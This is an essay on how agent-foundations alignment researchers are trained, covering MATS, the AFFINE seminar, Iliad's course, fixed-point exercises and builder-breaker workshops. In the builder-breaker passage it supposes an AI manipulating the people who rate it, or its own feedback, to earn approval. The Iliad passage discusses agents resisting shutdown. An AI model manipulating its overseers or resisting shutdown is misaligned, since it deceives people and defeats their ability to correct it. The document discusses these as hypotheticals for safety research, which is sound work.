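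MATS comes closest to the first test. In winter 2024–25, some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. MATS then offered places to other mentors, including some on its waiting list, but still filled only 77 of its 80 places. Three empty places are too few to suggest a serious shortage of mentors, and MATS does not report whether any of them were in theory.

The applications for summer 2026 are more suggestive. In the last stage, each mentor ranked the applicants they wanted, and those ranked too low went on a waiting list. Of the 75 people interested in theory whom at least one mentor had ranked, 36 (48%) received an offer. Of the other 114 ranked applicants, 90 (79%) did. Mentors seem to have wanted many people interested in theory for whom there was no place. The limit could have been mentors' time or MATS's budget, or theory mentors may simply have ranked more applicants.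 Some of the 36 probably went to mentors who run experiments, because applicants could choose several tracks.

MATS could distinguish these possibilities by publishing three numbers for each theory mentor: how many fellows the mentor was willing to take, how many places MATS would pay for, and how many fellows came. The limit is mentors' time if the first number is usually the smallest, and money if the second is.

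Only 5 to 15 theorists are available to mentor in agent foundations, so a funder could ask each of them directly, without a survey, how many more fellows they would take next year if someone else paid, and how much of their own research they would have to give up.

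## A trial of peer learning: the AFFINE seminar

If the few available theorists cannot take many more fellows, the fellows might teach each other. AFFINE tried this with 30 newcomers, who stayed together at a chateau near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. In its call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, AFFINE said participants would learn existing ideas and would not try to produce new research. Each would pick a topic, read about it, discuss it and then teach it to others, usually one person at a time.

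The organisers built an app that collected reading material and let participants mark the topics they were willing to explain. *AFFINE a retrospective*, which the organisers published about a month after the seminar, describes a typical day when someone hears a talk, uses the app to find a person who can explain geometric rationality (an alternative to the usual theory of maximizing expected value) and books a session for the next day. Permanent and visiting mentors gave talks, workshops and individual advice, but the organisers say participants learned mostly from each other.

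### Why the organisers relied on peers

One reason was the shortage of good mentors. MATS fellows reported an average of three hours a week with their mentors. At that rate, 30 participants would need 90 hours a week, more than the two full-time mentors AFFINE had planned on could have provided even if they had done nothing else.

The organisers' other reason, which they considered more important, was that working under a single mentor "fundamentally does not encourage the sort of heroic agency" they wanted. They thought participants would explore more freely without one. This reason would apply even if mentors were plentiful. It resembles Benson-Tilsen's worry that newcomers absorb a senior researcher's assumptions and take years to question them.

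AFFINE's own plans slightly weaken this second argument, because it wants each participant at its next seminar to have a particular mentor to turn to for open-ended guidance. The first seminar was also a poor test of learning without mentors, since 19 mentors took part.

Peer teaching may create difficulties for independent thinkers. AFFINE looked for "decent team players" and intended to choose people for a longer fellowship partly by how well they had helped others. Richard Ngo, who later mentored at the seminar, objected that this was a bad way to select outstanding scientists and might exclude some of the most interesting applicants. An organiser who goes by plex replied that he wanted to keep out only people who were recklessly disruptive or too closed-minded for a good conversation, and that eccentric or disagreeable truth-seekers were welcome. But a programme in which participants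 teach each other needs people who like teaching. If Soares is right that research leaders seldom build on each other's work, some future leaders may not like teaching their peers.

### From the plan to the event

AFFINE's appeal for funding, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), describes a plan for four week-long phases. In the first week, participants would rotate through small groups to meet everyone else while starting on the basics. In the second they would form stable pods of three to five people, and in the third they would do their most intensive work in these pods. The last week would be for presentations, reflection and deciding what to do next.

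| | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 35 | 30 |
| Dates | 13 March to 13 April | 28 April to 28 May |
| Groups | Stable pods from the second week | One-to-one sessions and informal groups |
| Working week | Five days, with weekends free | Talks and workshops on four days, sessions run by participants on two |
| Afterwards | A year-long fellowship for about ten people | No fellowship yet a month later |

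Linda Linsefors, who has run AI Safety Camp, thought stable pods were a mistake. plex largely agreed, and explained that another organiser had written that part of the plan. He thought fixed groups suit people who are doing a project together and need to understand each other's thinking closely, but that people learning existing ideas gain more from mixing, because someone who has just understood a topic can teach it to many others. Neither of AFFINE's accounts of the month mentions pods, so the seminar probably used the more flexible arrangement.

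A private donor covered the seminar's budget of $179,520. That is about $6,000 for each of the 30 participants, including food, lodging and the organisers' pay. Altair had paid each of Dovetail's first four fellows about the same amount by the time he wrote his retrospective.

The participants' attitude caused more trouble than the schedule. The organisers told them nobody would judge them on output or how many concepts they learned, but the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told everyone to stop, because they were focusing far too much on producing visible results. According to the retrospective, stating the goal outright finally helped. The goal was ambitious theoretical work that nobody could get far with in a month.

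Benson-Tilsen had warned in a comment on the plan that having participants present their learning could create a pressure to publish or perish. He suggested giving full credit to a talk about a basic question that the speaker had kept studying without solving, including why the obvious answers were unsatisfactory. plex replied that the presentations would normally be about existing ideas, but participants felt the pressure anyway.

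The participants did not correct the problem among themselves; someone more experienced had to notice that they were heading the wrong way, as a senior theorist does for a fellow. One attendee, who called AFFINE the best AI safety event they had ever been to, doubted that the correction would have happened without organisers who understood the alignment problem deeply. But the organisers needed only one meeting to give 30 people the same advice, so teaching newcomers as a group can save an expert's time even when peers can't replace the expert.

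It is harder to tell whether the advice worked. The organisers wanted participants to think freely, and they believe this eventually happened, but they admit they can't measure it. Their evidence is how many whiteboards participants filled and refilled instead of reading or writing papers.

### The survey a month later

The organisers surveyed participants a month after the seminar. On a scale of one to ten, the average scores were 9.1 for how strongly participants would recommend it, 8.6 for its impact on their model of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity, and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. Participants had also carried out most of the plans they made during the month.

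The average participant was still in contact with 7.3 people from the seminar, and would consider asking more than ten for a small favour such as reviewing a post. The contact figure may be the most useful result, since it is about what people did rather than how they felt. If all these contacts were fellow participants, the average participant had kept up with about a quarter of the other 29. A newcomer who knows seven people with the same background reading has people to send a draft to, which someone working alone may not.

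The 8.6 is much harder to interpret. It measures how much participants thought their understanding had changed, and a month of persuasive but mistaken ideas could produce the same score. AFFINE had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have learned from a month of reading at home. AFFINE also did not ask participants for research, so there are no theorems to examine, whereas Dovetail's fellows produced some.

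High ratings are also an unreliable guide to learning. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups to one of two workshops. Some students took part in an experiment and analysed their own class's data, while the others only heard about the experiment and analysed data that someone else had prepared. The active workshop led to greater knowledge and confidence but no greater satisfaction, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the benefit. AFFINE's ratings could easily overstate how much participants learned, because they had spent a month in a chateau with new friends.

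The averages also include some participants who wanted to work in governance or public communication rather than research. They told the organisers that AFFINE had been much more useful to them than governance events. The organisers at first saw their presence as a flaw in a theory seminar, but now want to invite such people deliberately. That may well be good for AI policy, but it leaves fewer places for people who might become theorists.

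### What research on peer teaching supports

In its appeal for funding, AFFINE also made a claim that is easier to check. It said participants would teach each other because research shows that peer instruction "produces dramatically better retention than traditional formats".

Hundreds of instructors use Peer Instruction, a method Eric Mazur introduced in physics courses at Harvard in 1991. The lecturer gives a short presentation, then asks a conceptual question. Students answer on their own after a minute or two, then spend two to four minutes trying to convince their neighbours of their answers. They answer again, and the lecturer explains the correct answer.

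Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, compared classes from different years. Students in the calculus-based course took a standard test of basic mechanics, the Force Concept Inventory, before and after the teaching. Crouch and Mazur then calculated the normalized gain,

g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

where the scores are class averages in per cent. It gives the share of the possible improvement that a class achieved. The gain was 0.25 with ordinary lectures in 1990, 0.49 with Peer Instruction in 1991 and 0.74 by 1997. Much of the later rise may come from other changes, such as a new textbook and group work in discussion sections. Even the first jump is a little uncertain, because the 1990 class took no test at the start and Crouch and Mazur had to estimate its score from later classes.

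Students also got better at calculation. The 1991 class averaged 69% on the 1985 final examination, against 63% for the students who originally took it. The effect size was 0.34, or about a third of a standard deviation, which would move an average student to about the 63rd percentile of the earlier class. On a single examination problem in another course, students taught with Peer Instruction in 2000 averaged 7.4 out of 10, while students taught by lecture a year earlier averaged 5.5, an effect size of 0.57.

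Most of these figures measure understanding during or at the end of a course rather than retention. The best evidence on retention comes from the algebra-based course, where the 1998 and 1999 classes took the mechanics test in the first week of the following semester. Students from the Peer Instruction class scored 83% and those from the lecture class 69%. This large difference supports AFFINE's claim over some weeks. But different people taught the two classes, and only students who went on to the next course took the test.

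Active learning in general has much broader support. A 2014 meta-analysis by Freeman and colleagues combined 225 studies of science, engineering and mathematics classes. *The Metamorphosing Professor* reports that the average failure rate was 33.8% in lecture courses and 21.8% in courses with active learning, and that the benefits did not depend on class size or course level. The effect size for achievement was 0.47. However, Freeman and colleagues' definition of active learning includes much more than students teaching each other. *Process oriented guided inquiry learning (POGIL®) marginally effects student achievement measures* examined one well-defined method, in which small groups work through structured questions. It found a similar reduction in failures but a smaller effect size for achievement, 0.29.

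The results are less consistent in medical education, where students need more specialised knowledge. *Effectiveness of Peer-assisted learning in medical education* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2025) combined 81 randomized trials and found that students learned more from peers than from traditional teaching overall, though perhaps not in subjects that demand highly specialised knowledge. *Mazur's Peer Instruction in Medical Education* (Aldalou, Kizer and colleagues, 2026) found 17 studies, but could include only four in a meta-analysis that compared Mazur's method with a control group. The 17 studies also differed so much in design, length and tests that it is hard to generalise from them.

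*Do active learning techniques promote higher academic performance* describes what may be the closest parallel to AFFINE, an online anatomy course for 170 master's students. The course used four active methods, including the jigsaw, in which each student learns part of the material and teaches it to the others. None of the four methods led to final results significantly different from the control group's.

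All of these courses used questions with known answers. Crouch and Mazur found that discussion substantially increased the number of correct answers only if between 35% and 70% of students were right beforehand, and that it helped most at around 50%. A simple model suggests why. If a share p of the class is right and students talk in random pairs, the share who are wrong but have a partner who is right is p(1 − p). This is 25% when half the class is right, but less than 5% when one student in twenty is. On an open question about agents, p may be close to zero.

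Physics students also had good ways of recognising a correct argument. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one only 6% of the time, and the lecturer settled the matter a few minutes later. Two newcomers to alignment who disagree about whether a definition of a goal is good need a senior theorist in the room to settle it.

The education research therefore supports using peers for much of what AFFINE did in its month, such as explaining known results about how measures fail when people optimize for them. It is not evidence that peers can teach research taste, because none of the studies cited here measured whether students became better at choosing problems.

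### Mayer's objection and Bagiński's reply

Before the seminar, Johannes Mayer made a similar point about the plan. Mayer thought the organisers had no model of how people become good at alignment research, and that studying the literature would not reliably make them good at it. A researcher needs to notice their own confusion and keep thinking when there is no obvious next step, looking at the problem from different angles until they make progress.

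Mayer had tried to teach this, and the main difficulty was getting people to seriously attempt the hard problems. Some students drifted to tractable but unimportant problems. Others turned to reading or studying mathematics, which Mayer regarded as an escape. Linear algebra may be hard, but a student always knows what to do next. This resembles Wentworth's story of Carol, except that studying can look like preparation for the hard problems.

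Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE and had himself been a PIBBSS fellow under Benson-Tilsen in 2024, replied that the organisers knew about these difficulties and did intend to teach the skills. He wanted people to spend the seminar and the first two months of the year-long fellowship understanding the problem, so that they would know which approaches fail, and why, and could avoid repeating them. Those who grasped the main points best would then be the most promising people to learn research skills over the rest of the year. He didn't expect most of them to succeed, but thought that even a partial understanding would improve public discussion and policy.

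This teaching order is sensible, but it left most of the training in research skills to a fellowship that AFFINE could not yet pay for. The organisers had estimated that the seminar alone would provide 44% of the value of the full programme. Another $60,000 would raise this to 70% by supporting perhaps three to seven people on very small stipends, and the whole fellowship would cost about $1.6 million. Benson-Tilsen had urged donors to fund at least the smaller version. He thought that learning to approach the alignment problem probably takes years, and that much of what participants gained in a month might go to waste without longer support.

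Mayer later mentored at the seminar, and AFFINE's plans have moved towards Mayer's view. The next seminar is to include workshops on research skills, such as builder-breaker, an exercise in which people propose solutions and then try to find their flaws. AFFINE also wants to study MIRI's old workshops and the training that Wentworth ran at MATS. Mayer had said Wentworth was the only person who had thought seriously about teaching these skills and then tried it on a fairly large scale.

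### The online wing and the next seminar

AFFINE received so many applications that it added an online version two weeks before the start. In *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, Bagiński and Roberts offered live or recorded talks, discussions with other online participants and a chat server shared with the people at the chateau, but no projects with a mentor. They expected online participants to spend 5 to 10 hours a week, compared with about 40 on site.

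Streaming a talk to more people takes a mentor almost no extra time. But the online participants missed out on standing around a whiteboard and thinking, which the organisers came to see as the most valuable activity. AFFINE could learn something about its value by giving in-person and online participants the same test before and after the next seminar. The comparison would be rough, since the two groups spend different amounts of time on the seminar and people choose which one to apply for.

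The organisers want the next seminar to have fewer scheduled activities and a clearer purpose from the first day. It would begin with the hard problems and the shortcomings of existing models. They also want the app to match people by how they think about a problem rather than by which articles they have read.

In the retrospective, the organisers hoped to hold this second seminar as early as the end of 2026, but a funding request from about the same time puts it in January. The requested money would pay the three core organisers the minimum wage for two months of preparation. AFFINE has received $10,000 for preparing events, and its organisers have talked to the PIBBSS organisers about working together.

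They still want to run a longer fellowship as well. It would need much more of the mentors' time than the seminar did, since giving ten fellows three hours each per week would take 30 hours a week for most of a year.

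## Taught courses and exercise sets

A course takes less of an expert's time than a longer AFFINE fellowship, which would need its mentors again for every new group. Good notes and exercises only have to be written once, and other people can teach from them. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, started such a course in April 2026.

### The Iliad Intensive

The first Iliad Intensive ran for four weeks in London. It had 20 modules, one for each working day, with about six and a half hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in all. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants and gave each $5,000 for travel and housing. It looked mainly for the mathematical skill that comes with a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, but the bar was not especially high. When someone with three undergraduate courses and some self-taught linear algebra and real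 analysis asked about applying, Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for admission in April.

About 15 researchers wrote the Intensive's materials, each on a subject they knew well. They also borrowed material from ARENA, an alignment engineering course that finished its eighth run in June. On the day about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, students could either work through Iliad's sheet of proofs or take ARENA's introductory day. Iliad's *Announcement* describes a separate three-month fellowship for mentored research, so the Intensive's staff don't have to find each student a research problem.

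*The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026), released in May, contains the course's notes and exercises, with solutions to the mathematical ones. The course spends one day each on agent foundations, idealised agents, world models and abstractions. The agent foundations day includes coherence arguments, the obstacles to an agent trusting a modified version of itself, reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, two decision theories and the thermodynamics of optimization. Students have about an hour for each topic, which is enough to learn what the terms mean, but they will need much longer before they can do research with them.

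The exercises on idealised agents go deeper. Students build up AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers many possible environments at once, gives each a weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. One result they prove is that its predictions converge to the truth. The main idea fits in a few lines. Suppose the agent gives the true environment a starting weight w. Its combined prediction ξ then gives any series of observations x at least w times the probability μ(x) that the true environment gives it, so

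ln( μ(x) / ξ(x) ) ≤ ln(1/w)

no matter how long the series is. The left side measures how much worse the agent has predicted than someone who knew the truth from the start. If w is one in a thousand, the total can never exceed 6.9, even over an infinite life, so on average the errors must eventually become negligible. But this covers only what the agent actually observes. An agent that never opens a certain door can be wrong forever about what is behind it.

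Lang and colleagues report that participants generally liked the course and would recommend it, and that most thought it would be hard to find the same thing elsewhere. Teaching quality varied more than the organisers wanted, and some participants were not convinced by the choice of topics. Testing participants before and after the course would show how much they learned. This would be easier to arrange than at AFFINE because the course has exercises with known answers.

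Iliad scheduled five more Intensives for 2026, in London and Berkeley, one of them shortened to three weeks. There seems to be no public account yet of how they went.

### An error in the notes

The sharpest criticism of the materials concerned a few sentences in the agent foundations module. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade in a circle, so anyone can drain its money. According to the notes, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must therefore behave as if it had consistent preferences that can be represented by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. One commenter was surprised to see this claim, having argued against it in an earlier post that the notes did not mention.

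The claim fails for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose someone prefers a trip to Rome with £10 to the same trip without it, but has no preference between either trip and one to Paris. They could swap Rome with £10 for Paris, and then Paris for Rome without the money, and end up worse off. But they can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already given up. Nobody can then exploit them, although no utility function fits their preferences. A utility function would have to give Paris the same number as both trips to Rome, but those two trips must have different numbers.

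Someone replied that the point was true and important, and that people find the argument compelling because so many real tasks, such as making a profit, do have a complete ranking of outcomes. They also asked for concrete examples of an agent with gaps in its preferences that performs such tasks well and still lets people shut it down. The mistake matters for alignment because an agent with no preference between being shut down early and running for longer might have no reason to resist shutdown, and a student who believed the notes would think such an agent impossible.

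Another module in the same course distinguishes theorems about when a utility function can represent preferences from stronger results about coherence, so an attentive student might have noticed the problem. Because the notes are widely used, the mistake misleads more people than the two or three fellows a mentor would mislead, but one comment is enough to correct it for all later readers.

### How far one expert's work can go

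If an expert spends W hours writing a module and T hours teaching it each time, then over r runs with s students each, the expert's time per student is

(W + r·T) / (r·s)

Suppose, as a guess, that a one-day module takes 60 hours to write and eight to teach. With 16 students per run, the author spends 4.25 hours per student on the first run. After six runs the average falls to about 1.1 hours, or about 0.7 if someone else teaches the last five. By contrast, a mentor who spends 30 hours on one MATS fellow has to spend another 30 on the next.

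People who never attend can also use the notes. The recommended reading list for a new group of Dovetail fellows includes the Iliad materials, with a comment that people really liked them. The materials are also the first suggested reading for the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto with room for 60 students, in person or online.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, a professor at the University of Toronto, teaches the course, which runs from 14 September to 9 December 2026. It has three hours of lectures a week and no formal prerequisites, and the grade depends on a final project that should make a new contribution to the field. A student who wants to do that project in agent foundations will have difficulty, because agency and decision theory come up only in week 10 and the project presentations begin in week 11. Liokumovich can lecture to 60 students at once,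 but his one office hour a week comes to one minute each if all the places are full, which leaves little time to help them choose good research projects.

Other universities have started similar courses. Aaron Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania this autumn, draws mainly on social choice, learning theory and game theory. Its topics include how to combine the preferences of many people and when an AI should let someone switch it off. Professors with a research background in these fields can teach such topics without having worked in agent foundations, so there are more potential teachers than senior theorists.

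A former mentee or collaborator can also teach. In spring 2025, Gergely and Kōshin organised a six-week online course in learning theory for people with roughly the ability of a university mathematics student. Gergely, who gave the lectures, has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had worked with Kosoy on the learning-theoretic agenda for two years. Newcomers to that agenda could therefore learn some of the background without taking up Kosoy's time.

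Each week had a lecture, a discussion and about two hours of problems. The course cost $200, which participants could earn back at $25 for each week they attended and $50 for finishing. Applicants had to attempt one fairly easy question and one hard one, which helped the organisers set the level and choose people of similar ability. Gergely and Kōshin reported "a very promising number of submissions". But the course's 24 hours covered only the beginning of the subject. The organisers had started from research-related questions that Gergely wrote for a workshop in 2024, and realised that teaching everything needed to answer them would take far longer.

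### An exercise worked through

People sometimes asked Scott Garrabrant what mathematics to study for agent foundations. In *Fixed Point Exercises* (2018), Garrabrant recommends taking the introductory class in every subfield and learning enough mathematics to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is a value x for which f(x) = x. The accompanying sequence, *Fixed Points*, contains about 30 exercises and some examples of research that uses the theorems.

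One of the easiest exercises concerns a row of points, each joined to the next by an edge. Every point is blue or green, with the left end blue and the right end green. The task is to prove that an odd number of edges join points of different colours.

The quickest proof is to walk along the row from left to right. The colour changes exactly when you cross an edge of mixed colours. You start on blue and end on green, so the colour changes an odd number of times.

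Another proof takes a little longer. Every edge has two ends, so count all the ends that are blue. A blue point inside the row is an end of two edges, and the blue point at the left is an end of one. If there are b blue points inside the row, the total is 2b + 1. Now count the same ends edge by edge. A mixed edge has one blue end, an edge between two blue points has two, and an edge between two green points has none. If e edges join two blue points, then

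number of mixed edges = 2b + 1 − 2e

which is always odd. For the row blue, blue, green, blue, green, b is 2 and e is 1, and there are three mixed edges.

A few exercises later, Garrabrant replaces the row with a large triangle cut into small ones, where counting still helps but walking along a line does not. Each point is now red, blue or green, with no red on the bottom side, no green on the left and no blue on the right. An odd number of the small triangles must have corners of all three colours. The bottom side runs from a blue corner to a green one, so by the first exercise it has an odd number of blue–green edges, and the other two sides have none.

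Adding up the blue–green sides of all the small triangles counts each such edge inside the large triangle twice and each one on the boundary once. The boundary has an odd number of these edges, so the total is odd. A triangle with all three colours contributes one, and any other triangle contributes none or two, so the number of three-coloured triangles is odd. The same method works in any number of dimensions.

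A student can solve the first exercise correctly with the quick proof and may not see why anyone would want another. Garrabrant knew what the later exercises would be and ordered them to reward the proof that generalises. A researcher choosing between two proofs has no later exercises to test them on, and has to guess which one will generalise.

### From coloured points to fixed points

The row of points also leads to the one-dimensional fixed point theorem: every continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. To prove this, we divide the interval into n equal parts. If f leaves one of the dividing points or ends unchanged, that point is a fixed point. Otherwise, we colour each point blue if f moves it to the right and green if f moves it to the left. Since 0 can only move right and 1 can only move left, 0 is blue and 1 is green.

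By the exercise, the number of mixed edges is odd, so there is at least one. Its endpoints are 1/n apart, and f moves them in opposite directions. As n grows, the mixed edges get shorter, and some sequence of them converges to a single point x. Because f is continuous, the blue ends imply that f(x) is at least x and the green ends imply that it is at most x, so f(x) = x.

For example, with the cosine function (in radians), the mixed edge runs from 0.7 to 0.8 for ten parts and from 0.73 to 0.74 for a hundred. The fixed point is about 0.739.

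An agent meets the same problem when it predicts its own actions. Suppose a robot believes that it will turn left with probability p, and holding this belief makes it turn left with probability f(p). Its belief is accurate only if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, the theorem guarantees that at least one value of p makes the belief accurate.

The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that turns right whenever it thinks left is at least as likely, and left otherwise, because f then jumps from 1 to 0 at one half. This f has no fixed point, so any belief the robot holds about its next turn is wrong. But if the robot may randomize with any probability when p is exactly one half, then one half becomes an accurate belief. The last exercise in the topological set is Kakutani's theorem, which covers functions that are allowed a range of values at some points. Reflective oracles, one of the research examples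 in the sequence, use a similar idea to let programs reason about other programs that are reasoning about them.

Garrabrant also asks students to consider how little these proofs reveal about where the fixed point is. One exercise is to find functions that change smoothly with a setting t but have no fixed point that changes smoothly with t. One answer is f(x) = x − t + 0.5, cut off below 0 and above 1. When t is just under 0.5, the only fixed point is 1, and when t is just over 0.5, it is 0. If f describes the robot, the theorem guarantees that an accurate belief exists, but a tiny change in the robot's circumstances can switch that belief from certainty that it will turn left to certainty that it won't.

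Garrabrant offers the exercises as preparation for thinking about agent foundations, but says they are not directly connected to AI safety. They need very little supervision. Participants in a summer fellows programme had tested them and found errors, and Garrabrant suggested that local groups do them together or that lone readers post their questions online. Below the introduction, a programmer asked how long it would take, at two hours a day, to get from basic algebra to reading one of MIRI's technical papers. Someone who had started that year in a similar position replied that they could now work through logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and offered to help.

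### Exercises without an answer sheet

John Wentworth tried to teach a different set of skills. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, by a participant named Rohan, describes six weeks of online workshops that Wentworth led for MATS in late 2022, four days a week and usually for about an hour. In one, participants could take any measurements they wanted before placing a cup to catch a ball rolling off a ramp, ideally on the first try. In another, they listed alignment proposals while their partners tried to find flaws in the proposals, and later looked for the failures that kept recurring.

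One theory workshop resembled a very short version of a term of agent foundations. Groups of two or three had about ten minutes to define mathematically what separates an agent from its surroundings, using as few assumptions as possible. Everyone then looked for mistakes in one group's definition, and finally asked what would go wrong if someone relied on it heavily, for example to keep an AI from interfering with things people care about. Nobody thought they had found the right definition, but Rohan found the exercise useful and fun, and was surprised by how easily interesting ideas came.

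The workshop on making conjectures went less well. Participants were supposed to turn an intuitive claim into a mathematical statement and try to prove it, but many wrote a definition and stopped there. Wentworth commented afterwards that he should have emphasised that a conjecture needs some properties to assume and others to derive from them. Cross's theorem at Dovetail, for example, assumes robustness and derives loops. Wentworth had run the same workshop before with people selected differently, and they had needed different help. Someone who knew the subject had to see what this group was missing, and a written version of the exercise would have let them all stop at the definition.

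Wentworth has also tried to pass on his judgement. In *Most people start with the same few bad ideas*, he describes training MATS participants to imagine what he or Eliezer Yudkowsky would say about an idea. He called the imagined person a "shoulder advisor" to keep that person's views separate from the participants' own. The training seems to have worked to some extent, since when he disagreed with one participant, the participant sometimes answered that their imaginary Wentworth had already said so. This partly answers Benson-Tilsen's worry about deference, because a newcomer can learn to predict an objection without accepting it.

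He tentatively thought the programme had moved the median participant forward by about three years, judging by their project ideas. He had no comparison group. He also judged the ideas by his own taste after spending weeks teaching participants to predict it, so they may have partly just got better at guessing what he would like. He thought most of the programme could serve many more people, but that the shoulder-advisor exercises required too many resources for most groups to copy.

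Builder-breaker is easier to copy. The builder proposes a way to make an AI safe, and the breaker looks for a case in which the proposal leads to disaster. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski traces this version to a report on eliciting latent knowledge, and prefers to treat it as a cooperative game in which both players want a good map of the possible plans. The builder should make as few assumptions as possible and state them all, and the breaker should choose counterexamples that each rule out many similar plans.

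A round based on one of Demski's examples might begin with a plan to reward an AI whenever people approve of what it does. The breaker replies that the AI may learn to manipulate those people, since this also earns approval. The builder then lets people also rate imagined situations, including one in which the AI manipulates its own feedback, so that they can give that situation a low score. The breaker answers that the AI might manipulate the people who do the rating. The players now need a precise definition of manipulation. Demski thinks agent foundations starts this way, when unclear words such as "agent", "values" and "optimization" keep holding up a plan.

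One reader objected that the game can lead people to abandon good plans over speculative dangers. If a breaker says that an AI might learn to pursue its reward signal, players may conclude that ordinary training is hopeless, when they could run an experiment to find out under what conditions this would happen. Demski replied that a builder is free to make that argument, and that the problem might be how people play. I think the objection is more serious for beginners, who can often see that a counterexample is possible but not whether it is likely enough to justify giving up a plan.

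*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) adapts the method for one person, and its author knows no other way to train intuitions about which overall solutions are promising. But the rules don't tell a newcomer how to come up with a proposal. *How to do theoretical research* says that the usual descriptions of this process leave out nearly everything a researcher does besides proposing solutions and generating counterexamples.

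### Which tasks exercises can take over

Senior theorists no longer need to spend much time teaching known material. Notes and solved exercises teach it well, and a professor, a former collaborator or a group of peers can explain whatever remains unclear. Solutions also reduce the work of checking proofs, although they help less when a student's argument is quite different from the printed one. A course with a timetable or a refundable fee provides some of the encouragement that a supervisor would otherwise give.

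Exercises are less useful for writing references. The entry questions for the learning theory course showed who could do the mathematics, but they couldn't show who was good at choosing questions, because someone else had chosen them.

The main difficulty is that set exercises come with information that research never provides. A student who is stuck on the coloured triangle exercise knows that the statement is true, that the earlier exercises probably help and that many others have solved it, so it makes sense to keep going. A Dovetail fellow who has spent a month on a definition of agency has no such assurance, because the definition may be impossible to find or may turn out to be useless. Solving hundreds of exercises would give the fellow better tools but very little practice at deciding when to abandon a problem.

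Wentworth's workshops and builder-breaker are closer to research than exercises with known answers, because nobody knows the solutions in advance. This also means they save much less of an expert's time, since an experienced person still has to notice when a group has missed the point.

A course could reduce this problem by using mistakes that theorists have already made. Students would get a plausible claim without knowing whether it is true, and would have to prove it or find what is wrong with it. The error in Iliad's notes would make a good exercise, with the trips to Rome and Paris as the answer. Exercises on theorems that were correct but turned out not to matter would be harder to write, since senior theorists often disagree about which theorems those are.

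## Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists as mentors

A professor of mathematics who has never thought about alignment can already do much of a mentor's job. Most professors have years of practice at dividing a large problem into pieces that a student can finish, and at noticing when a student is stuck. They would still have to learn the alignment problem and what theorists have already tried. A student would have to learn this too, as well as how to do research and how to supervise it. Retraining academics might therefore produce new mentors sooner than training students would.

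In the earlier example, where a tenth of the mentors leave each year, one outside recruit a year was enough to hold the pool at ten. With r recruits a year and no other source of mentors, the pool settles at r/d, where d is the share who leave each year, so two recruits a year would sustain twenty mentors in that example. It is harder to guess how many academics must start retraining for one of them to become a mentor in agent foundations.

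### From a residency to the Iliad Fellowship

The most direct attempt to recruit academics began in autumn 2025, when PIBBSS and Iliad invited applications for a research residency in London. They wanted people with a doctorate or postdoctoral experience in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, or the equivalent. The residency was to last six weeks, from 5 January to 13 February 2026, and pay $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely if they had to keep up an academic job.

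The organisers hoped that residents would afterwards raise money to start their own research groups or support other projects. Anyone who starts a group has to supervise its members, so the residency was also an indirect way to create mentors. Each resident was to finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help submit to funders such as Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI to seek funding for another 6 to 24 months of work.

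Residents would therefore spend most of their time choosing a problem, the task an academic's experience helps with least. Someone with ten published papers can usually judge whether a conjecture is feasible to prove, but may have no idea whether proving it would matter for alignment.

Of the 35 topics on the list of possible projects, PIBBSS and Iliad marked 20 as more developed, some with existing teams to join. Most of the marked topics concern how neural networks learn, or general theories of prediction and computation. Ten of the 15 unmarked topics belong to agent foundations, including rational preferences, tiling and embedded agency, which is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. The organisers left these open for residents to develop. So a mathematician who wanted to work on agents would have had the least existing work to build on and the greatest need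 for a senior theorist.

In 2026 Iliad turned the residency into two programmes, the taught Iliad Intensive and the Iliad Fellowship for mentored research. Iliad ran the first fellowship cohort with PIBBSS, by then called PrincInt. For the autumn cohort, Iliad offered $6,000 a month for travel and housing and selected people by "estimated mathematical strength". It then added three more cohorts before the end of the year (Iliad, 2026).

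| Cohort | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | June to August | London |
| Autumn 2026 | 7 September to 4 December | London |
| October 2026 | 11 weeks from early October | London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| November 2026 | 2 November to 5 February | London or San Francisco Bay Area |
| December 2026 | 1 December to 5 March | London or San Francisco Bay Area |

On this timetable, four cohorts overlapped in the first days of December, which seems inconsistent with a shortage of mentors. Iliad attributed the expansion to the number and quality of its applicants and its belief that little time remains before very powerful AI. It did not say how many fellows it would take, who would supervise them or where the extra mentors would come from.

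In early summer Iliad advertised for a curriculum developer who would also do research and mentor fellows, so it meant to employ some of its mentors. It also wanted an outreach specialist to build relationships with researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science. According to a listing by Effective Altruism, it advertised for a research manager as well, to track fellows' progress and pass messages between them and their mentors. By August it had 15 to 20 full-time staff (Iliad, 2026), little more than a year after it was founded. Its executive director, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had found the Intensive's 15 or so authors through a network built over years, and may well have found mentors in the same way.

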